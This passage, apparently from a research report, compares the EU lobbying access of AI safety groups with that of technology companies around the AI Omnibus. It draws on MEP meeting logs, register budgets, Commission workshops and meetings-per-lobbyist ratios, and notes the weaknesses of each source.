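| Voss | Shadow rapporteur | 0 | None | Pour Demain and SaferAI, in one shared entry |
| Cormand | None | 6 | None | PauseAI, GPAI Policy Lab |

Benifei's log is almost the opposite of McNamara's. Since January 2025 he has logged five meetings with safety groups, one with OpenAI, one with Meta and none with Anthropic. He coded only two meetings to the AI Omnibus, one with The Future Society on 13 January 2026 and one with the industrial company Siemens. A study of Benifei alone could conclude that safety groups had better access than the leading AI companies, the reverse of what a study of McNamara alone could conclude. Benifei had defended the duties for foundation models in 2023, so safety groups may have gone to him as an ally while companies concentrated on people they still had to persuade.

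Together the five MEPs have 32 entries with the AI Omnibus code. One entry lists a safety group, four list European Digital Rights or the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, and another lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies the social effects of AI. Digital-rights groups therefore had more recorded access on this file than safety groups, though far less than business. The sample leaves out Kokalari and nine of the shadow rapporteurs, so a full count could change both comparisons.

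A search of Benifei's log for meetings held "as shadow rapporteur" would find nothing on the AI Omnibus. It would miss his meeting with The Future Society, which may have been the most useful one a safety group had on the file. He became a shadow rapporteur on 28 January, fifteen days after that meeting, so the entry describes him as an ordinary member. MEPs often know that they will get a file before their appointment is official, and lobbyists often know too.

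The choice of search words causes similar trouble:

- McNamara's office also used the subject "AI Omnibus" for a meeting with Fair Seas, an Irish marine conservation campaign, on 3 March. This is presumably a mistake, and the entry has no procedure code (the reference number of a proposed law).
- Benifei logged a meeting with the Future of Life Institute and the university KU Leuven under "IA", the Italian abbreviation for AI. Cormand wrote "Omnibus IA" and "Tech omnibus".
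- The phrase "AI safety" appears in Benifei's log in October 2024, but the visitor was the chipmaker Intel.
- McNamara met European Digital Rights in November 2025 about an EU law on returning migrants. Searching by organisation would count this as a meeting about AI.

Procedure codes are more reliable than subject lines, but MEPs sometimes enter the wrong code. The AI Omnibus, 2025/0359, had a sister proposal on data protection, usually called the Digital Omnibus, with the next number, 2025/0360. MP of the Week's *Marina Kaljurand*, the log of the rapporteur on the data proposal, lists a meeting with the privacy group noyb on 20 May 2026 under the AI code. The AI negotiations had ended almost two weeks earlier, so the meeting was probably about data. One of Cormand's six entries, a meeting with Axeptio, which sells cookie-consent software, may also have the wrong code.

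### Contacts that are missing or hard to see

Voss, the EPP's negotiator in the civil liberties committee, declared 149 meetings in the sixteen months up to 24 November 2025, but apparently none in the following six months, which included the whole negotiation on the AI Omnibus. He may have stopped meeting lobbyists, left the work to his staff or stopped filing. MP of the Week warns that missing entries don't prove wrongdoing, and MEPs can still add them later. But the missing entries aren't evidence that no company or safety group reached him.

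On 1 September 2025, Voss logged about 140 organisations in a single entry titled "Copyright and generative AI", including Pour Demain, SaferAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This was presumably an event or a mass consultation. If a researcher splits the entry by organisation, as Integrity Watch EU does with Commission meetings, it adds as much to SaferAI's count as a private meeting with McNamara.

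PauseAI also reportedly held an event in Parliament in February 2026. Cormand logged a meeting with the group on 23 February under "Artificial Intelligence", which may have been part of or related to that event. PauseAI does not appear in the other four logs, but an MEP who only listened to a speech or talked to campaigners in the corridor would have had no scheduled meeting to declare. Cormand's entry lists PauseAI as "not in register". If that is right, Commission managers were not allowed to meet the group, although Cormand was.

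### The workshops before the proposal

By the time MEPs started work on the AI Omnibus, the Commission had decided which parts of the AI Act to reopen. It prepared the proposal partly through "reality checks", consultations in which invited organisations describe how a law works in practice. Bertuzzi and Tar (2025) reported in *‘Reality check’ discussions for digital amendments arranged by EU Commission* that the Commission would hold five from mid-September, on AI, cybersecurity, data, privacy and digital identity. Companies, trade groups and civil society could point out problems with existing laws.

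Vranken asked the Commission for the lists of those who were invited or attended. The workshops had 138 attendees, of which 114 (83 per cent) were companies and nine (6.5 per cent) were civil-society organisations, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). The gap was wider than in MEPs' 2023 meetings with lobbyists, about two-thirds of which were with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

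The totals cover all five workshops, so they don't show who attended the one on AI, or whether any of the nine civil-society organisations was a safety group. They also don't show whether so few came because the Commission invited few non-profits or because many declined. Separate lists of invitees and attendees for each workshop would show this. The format may also have favoured companies, since they can describe what it costs them to comply with a law, while a group worried about future accidents has less to report.

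In January 2026 the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the resulting AI and data proposals with what technology companies had asked for. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* traces "Big Tech's fingerprints" through both. LobbyControl says the proposals closely mirror the demands of large companies and of associations such as DOT Europe and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

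This kind of comparison is better evidence than the attendance figures because it concerns the content of the law, but it shows only whether companies got what they asked for, not whether their lobbying was the reason. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had named the AI Act as a target for deregulation, and the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The Commission could have proposed a delay for either reason. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. Meta complained that the proposals fell "significantly short" and called for a "complete overhaul" of EU digital law.

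McNamara shared some of the watchdogs' suspicion. At a committee hearing, he said that many of the changes mirrored requests from large American technology companies, and asked whether those demands lay behind some governments' calls for a delay (IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles digital omnibus skepticism*). His log on the file consists mostly of business meetings, yet he was publicly sceptical of what business had obtained. In *Ireland's digital moment*, his article after the vote, he gave more weight to the late standards, which he called a "stark, practical crisis" (McNamara, 2026). Both explanations can be true, since companies can use a real problem to argue for a delay they wanted anyway.

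### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission's proposal was mainly about high-risk AI systems. Most of the duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them until standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also wanted to end companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI, and have governments and the Commission encourage such training instead.

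Parliament accepted the idea of a delay but wanted providers to keep some responsibility for training, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. MEPs adopted that position by 569 votes to 45. The Council had agreed its own position on 13 March, and the two sides reached a deal on 7 May.

The talks had nearly failed a week earlier. Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026) accused the EPP and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen of halting them after twelve hours, on orders from the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and Ursula von der Leyen. This is one party's account of its opponents, but if it is accurate, the most important intervention in the negotiation came from Merz and von der Leyen, and MEPs' logs could not show who had lobbied them.

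On 16 June Parliament approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Parliament's summary says the law postpones parts of the AI Act so that standards and support measures are in place first. Companies that develop or use high-risk systems got the delay they had asked for. Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, and most of the lost votes seem to have become abstentions. Some MEPs may have abstained because they thought their negotiators gave away too much, and others because they wanted deeper cuts.

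Safety groups had less at stake. The Commission did not propose changing the core duties of developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, and the final deal doesn't appear to have reopened them. When The Future Society and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders in the autumn, they asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, not the return of duties that the Omnibus had removed.

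The proposal did affect developers of these models in other ways. The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and companies with generative AI already on the market would get more time to label its output as artificial. A safety group might have welcomed the first change and had little interest in the second. OpenAI had a direct interest in both, which could explain why it asked for a meeting in March.

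Safety groups still had one reason to follow the file closely, which was that once a law is open for amendment, MEPs and governments can try to change other parts of it. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted a risk that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original deal. The Future Society may have met Benifei in January to keep the rules for general-purpose models out of the negotiation. If so, it got what it wanted with a single recorded meeting, but there is no sign that anyone with enough votes was trying to reopen those rules.

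Low stakes are therefore a plausible reason why no safety groups appear in McNamara's 19 meetings. Digital-rights groups, which care more about high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, asked for meetings on the file and got some. McNamara had also met three safety groups in 2025 about the Code, the implementation of the Act and research funding. A researcher would need to see the meeting requests his office turned down to know whether safety groups lacked interest or were refused, but MEPs don't have to publish those requests.

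## Technology-industry lobbying compared with that of safety groups

The logs of five MEPs are too small a sample to compare the two sides across Brussels. The most widely quoted totals for the technology industry come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which have added up the register entries of digital companies and their associations every two years since 2021. In October 2025 they put the industry's declared spending on EU lobbying at €151 million a year. No such total exists for safety groups because non-profits don't have to declare a lobbying budget, so a comparison has to rely on the few groups with known figures.

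### What the industry declares

The 2021 figures below come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021). For later years, the spending and staff figures come from The Brussels Times, and those for the ten biggest spenders come from Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. The number of organisations in 2025 comes from TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025), and the number in 2023 comes from a Spanish-language summary on the website of Cuba's Ministry of Communications.

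| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared spending | €97 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Ten biggest spenders | €32 million | €40 million | €49 million |
| Companies and associations | 612 | 565 | 733 |
| Lobbyists (FTE) | Not found | 699 | 890 |
| Average spending per organisation | €158,000 | €200,000 | €206,000 |

Between 2023 and 2025 total spending rose by 34 per cent and the number of organisations by 30 per cent, so the average budget hardly changed. Some of the newly registered organisations were also new to Brussels, and Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among them. Others may have lobbied for years and registered only because of the 2025 rules on meetings, so the €38 million increase probably overstates the growth in lobbying. The ten biggest spenders account for €9 million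 of the increase. Late registration is less likely to explain that part, since companies such as Meta and Amazon were already declaring budgets in 2020.

The June 2026 "lobby league" gives a much lower figure for technology, €73 million, because it counts only the 23 companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. LobbyControl lists Meta at €10 million or more, Amazon at €9 million, Apple at €8 million and Microsoft at €7 million. The 23 declare 58 per cent more than in 2020. Technology is now ahead of finance (€66.75 million) and energy (€52 million).

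### Which companies the meeting figures cover

The October 2025 study also counted meetings in the first half of that year. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 146 with the Commission and 232 with MEPs. The breakdown in AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* shows that these meetings cover five companies, whereas the spending and staff figures that Digital Watch gives next to them cover the whole industry.

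| Company | Declared budget (October 2025) | Commission meetings | Meetings with MEPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | €7 million | 43 | 49 |
| Microsoft | €7 million | 36 | 34 |
| Google | €4.5 million | 35 | 47 |
| Apple | €7 million | 29 | 47 |
| Meta | €10 million | 27 | 63 |
| Total given in the study | | 146 | 232 |

The companies' own counts add up to 170 and 240, more than the watchdogs' totals, presumably because two or more of the companies attended some meetings together and the watchdogs counted each of those meetings once. Integrity Watch EU would report the higher numbers because it splits meetings by organisation. *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (MLex, 2025) quotes the watchdogs' claim that "Big Tech" held three lobbying meetings a day, which also fits the figures for these five companies if it means working days.

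Even among the five, spending does not reliably indicate access. Meta had the largest budget but the fewest meetings with the Commission, eight fewer than Google, which had the smallest budget. Meta did have the most meetings with MEPs, so it may have concentrated on Parliament.

The totals leave out more than 700 other digital organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the trade association DigitalEurope. There is no matching count of safety groups' meetings for the same six months. McNamara's log alone lists two, so there were at least two, but the full number is unknown.

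Badges for Parliament's buildings are easier to compare. The industry's lobbyists held 437 of them, while the Future of Life Institute had none in March 2026 and The Future Society had none in September 2024. The share of the industry's lobbyists who hold a badge can't be calculated from these figures, because badges are issued to individuals and the industry's total of 890 lobbyists is in full-time equivalents.

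### The ratios and their corrections

The Future of Life Institute reported €446,619 for its EU advocacy in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. Meta's lobbying budget is more than 22 times that amount. The technology industry has 890 full-time-equivalent (FTE) lobbyists, about 270 times the institute's 3.25. If The Future Society's 2 FTE and the Centre for the Governance of AI's unconfirmed 1.1 are included, the industry has about 140 times as many lobbyists as the three groups combined.

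These ratios compare lobbying on every digital law with the work of groups that focus mainly on AI. Technology companies also lobby on competition, online platforms, privacy, data centres and telecoms. According to AppleInsider, AI came up in 58 of the five companies' meetings. This figure comes straight after the Commission meetings in the article, so the total is probably those 146 meetings, which makes the share 40 per cent. If the total is all 378 meetings, the share is 15 per cent. Applying both shares to the budgets and staff gives a rough idea of the gap on AI alone.

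| Compared with the Future of Life Institute | All digital lobbying | If 40% concerns AI | If 15% concerns AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's budget | 22 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| The industry's budget | 338 times | 134 times | 52 times |
| The industry's staff | 274 times | 109 times | 42 times |

The table is based on the assumption that five companies' meetings are a fair guide to how the whole industry spends its time and money, which they may not be. A meeting that touched on AI may have been mostly about something else. The institute's figures need a similar correction because it also works on autonomous weapons. Still, under almost any reasonable assumption, the industry has at least several dozen times the institute's resources for lobbying on AI.

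The average digital organisation has 1.2 FTE lobbyists and declares a lobbying budget of €206,000, or about €141,000 without the ten biggest spenders. The institute has more than twice the average staff and budget, and The Future Society also has more staff than average. Both are therefore fairly large by the standards of the Brussels technology lobby, but there are very few groups like them and hundreds of technology companies.

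### How far to trust the budgets

The watchdogs used the lowest figure in each company's budget bracket, according to the news story *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, so their totals are probably too low if the declarations are honest. Meta is in the top bracket, which has no upper limit, so its declared budget is at least 22 times the institute's.

One way to test a declaration is to divide the declared spending by the number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) lobbyists. The digital industry declares about €170,000 per FTE. The institute's figure is €137,000 based on its March 2026 staff, or €179,000 based on the 2.5 FTE recorded earlier. These figures are close enough to the industry's to suggest that the institute's voluntary estimate covers roughly the same kinds of cost as the companies' declarations.

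Some other entries fail the same test badly. The European Biogas Association declares 12 FTE lobbyists and a budget of less than €100,000, which leaves at most about €8,300 each. It also reports paying €156,000 to outside consultants, more than its declared budget. The Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo has seven FTE lobbyists and declares less than €400,000. LobbyControl suspects that under-reporting is common, but none of the doubtful low budgets its report describes belongs to a technology company.

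Exaggerated budgets may be a bigger problem than under-reported ones in the amount of money involved. After the two watchdogs complained in 2025, the register's Secretariat found that nine corporate lobbies had substantially under-reported their spending. Their corrections and other additions came to €2.45 million, while reductions and deleted entries came to €45.3 million, more than 18 times as much.

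But exaggerated entries are also easier to spot, because they often come from little-known organisations with no office in Brussels. The watchdogs removed 16 such entries from the 189 that declared at least €1 million in 2026. It is much harder to find a large company that has left out half its costs, so the results of the complaint don't show that under-reporting is rare.

The industry total may also count trade association fees twice. It includes DigitalEurope's own budget, and some of the biggest spenders are DigitalEurope members. If a member reports its fees to the association as lobbying costs, the same money is in both budgets.

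Even if a company reports its lobbying budget accurately, the register does not show the value of its political allies. According to LobbyControl, Meta's lobbyist Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would ask Donald Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. No safety group has a comparable ally.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are closer counterparts to the safety groups than Meta or Apple, because AI is their main business and they lobby on the same rules for general-purpose models. No reliable figures from their EU register entries have been found. OpenAI has an entry, since the record of one of McNamara's meetings links to it. Anthropic and Mistral should also have entries if the Commission has followed its own rules when meeting them.

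None of the three companies was in the top ten of the October 2025 ranking, where the tenth-biggest spender declared about €2 million. Each had therefore probably declared no more than that, or less than five times the Future of Life Institute's figure. This gap is much smaller than the one with Meta. It could have widened since, because register budgets describe a past financial year and the three companies had only recently arrived in Brussels.

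Germany's register allows a direct comparison because it shows lobbying spending by both companies and non-profits. The German Bundestag's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026) lists spending of between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both declared nothing for that year. These sums cover only lobbying of the German parliament and government, but Germany's position on the AI Act had a lot of influence in the Council.

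Mistral's meetings suggest it has better access than its size would imply. *Meetings with Mistral AI*, a request for documents by the journalist Pouré, lists meetings with three commissioners in 2025: Stéphane Séjourné in March, and Michael McGrath and Ekaterina Zaharieva in October. All of The Future Society's recorded meetings were with cabinet staff. Mistral is one of the few European companies that develop advanced models, and the Commission wants more of them, so commissioners had their own reasons to meet with it.

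### Meetings per lobbyist

Dividing an organisation's logged Commission meetings by its number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) lobbyists adjusts for the size of its team. Few organisations have published both figures for a known period. The calculations below use each organisation's latest known staff figure, and the calculation for the five technology companies also requires an estimate of their staff.

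| Organisation | Commission meetings | FTE lobbyists | Meetings per FTE per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, October 2023 to September 2024 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| The Future Society, 2018 to September 2024 | 7 listed, probably 6 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Agora, 2016 to February 2025 | 32 | 6.95 | About 0.5 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, first half of 2025 | 170 | About 209 (estimated) | About 1.6 |
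| Leonardo, January to May 2026 | 12 | 7 | About 4 |

The estimate of 209 lobbyists comes from dividing the five companies' combined budget of €35.5 million by the industry average of €170,000 per lobbyist. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, also puts their combined spending in 2025 at more than €35 million. But large companies probably pay more than the average per lobbyist, and part of their budgets goes to consultancies. If they have only half as many lobbyists as estimated, their ratio doubles to just over 3.

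The Future Society's ratio for its busiest year is therefore in the same range as the big companies'. Its ratio counts only high-level meetings, while theirs may include some with managers. Over six years, its ratio is close to Agora's and well below the companies'. The table excludes the institute's seven unconfirmed meetings because they have no dates.

A high ratio doesn't mean that a group lobbies well. It rises if the group understates its staff, and one extra meeting in a year adds 0.5 to The Future Society's ratio but less than 0.01 to the five companies'. Large teams also do a lot of work that produces no Commission meeting, such as lobbying MEPs and governments or following dozens of laws at once. The ratio does suggest that a small group can get a hearing without a large staff, at least when its subject is on the agenda. The total number of meetings also matters, because 170 meetings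 give the five companies far more chances to raise their concerns than five meetings gave The Future Society.

The consultancy EUmatrix uses staff numbers in the opposite way. Its index of how much each Commission official consults outside organisations gives more points for meeting an organisation with a bigger lobbying team. In its example, a meeting with Deutsche Bank is worth 3.9 points and one with the European Climate Foundation 15. EUmatrix justifies this by treating team size as a sign of an organisation's share in the economy and society, but the example casts doubt on that, since the foundation does not have four times the economic weight of Germany's largest bank. On this scale, a meeting with the Future of Life Institute would be worth 3.25 points.

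### Who gets meetings with the Commission

Across all subjects, 16 per cent of the Commission's meetings in the current term involved NGOs, according to Kergueno. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represent corporate interests. Companies and trade associations make up 47 per cent of the register, and NGOs 27 per cent.

The Table.Media analysis of commissioners' cabinets in 2025 found a similar pattern. According to The Good Lobby's (2026) summary, individual companies had 40 per cent of the meetings, trade associations 29 per cent and NGOs 16 per cent, down from 22 per cent in von der Leyen's first term. The cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, held 84 per cent of its meetings with business and 7 per cent with NGOs. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026) names Airbus as the company with the most cabinet meetings.

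The wider disclosure rules can't explain the fall in NGOs' share of meetings from 22 to 16 per cent, because cabinets had to publish their meetings throughout both terms. The Good Lobby also says that meetings with NGOs have "fallen sharply", but the percentages don't establish that. Companies had a record number of cabinet meetings in 2025. If the total number of meetings a year rose by 38 per cent, NGOs could have had as many as before and their share would still have fallen by this much.

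These shares are also weak evidence about AI safety groups. The register has separate categories for think tanks and academic institutions, so some safety groups may not count as NGOs. The NGO label also covers some organisations that readers might not expect. Kergueno pointed out that von der Leyen had published three meetings in her new term by April 2025, and the only one with a self-described NGO was with the World Economic Forum.

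EUmatrix found that on digital policy, the largest companies tend to deal with cabinets themselves, while DigitalEurope works more with the Commission's departments. Its index ranked Werner Stengg, now in Henna Virkkunen's cabinet, first among cabinet members on digital subjects. Stengg was also The Future Society's main contact in 2023 and 2024. The group had therefore reached one of the officials technology lobbyists most want to see, but its influence would depend on how he weighed its arguments against theirs.

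### Privileged access or the natural result of regulation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think the Commission gives industry "privileged access" and should stop. They want "lobby firewalls" to protect digital rights, modelled on the EU's existing commitment to shield its decisions from tobacco lobbying. They see companies' growing access as "both a cause, and a reflection" of the Commission's deregulation agenda. The claim that access is a cause is harder to prove, because a Commission that had already decided to cut rules would also invite more companies to say which ones.

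Defenders of industry's access argue that officials meet companies because companies have to follow the rules. EUmatrix, which sells data to public affairs professionals, finds trade associations' access unsurprising, given the jobs, taxes and products their members provide. It also found NGOs "remarkably prominent" in meetings with commissioners and cabinets. Companies say that lobbying helps lawmakers understand complex markets. DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told The Brussels Times that her association had grown because manufacturing, healthcare, defence and other industries were becoming more digital. In *Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (2024), Transparency International EU, a critic of the companies, also calls their heavy lobbying "no surprise", since the EU has led the way in regulating the online economy.

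Businesses have 69 per cent of cabinet meetings and NGOs have 16 per cent, partly because more businesses are registered. If every registered organisation had an equal chance of a meeting, business would have about 47 per cent and NGOs 27 per cent. A registered business therefore gets roughly two and a half times as many cabinet meetings as a registered NGO. Direct regulation could account for much of this remaining gap, since a company facing a new duty has more reason to ask for a meeting than a charity with a general interest in the subject. How much of the gap it explains is unclear without a list of refused requests.

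The argument about information is strongest for the companies that develop advanced AI. In May 2026 the Commission was trying to get access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was offering access to its own cybersecurity model, but that talks with Anthropic were at an earlier stage, after only four or five meetings (Sharecast News, 2026). The Future Society has about that many recorded high-level meetings on AI in total. Later that month, officials planned to fly to San Francisco to learn more about the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

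A safety group can advise the Commission on how to test such a model, but only Anthropic can provide it. The Commission needed these meetings at least as much as the company did. They may not appear in the public log, because there is an exemption for information that officials request. If they do, they will count toward industry's total just as meetings that a company requested in order to weaken a rule would.
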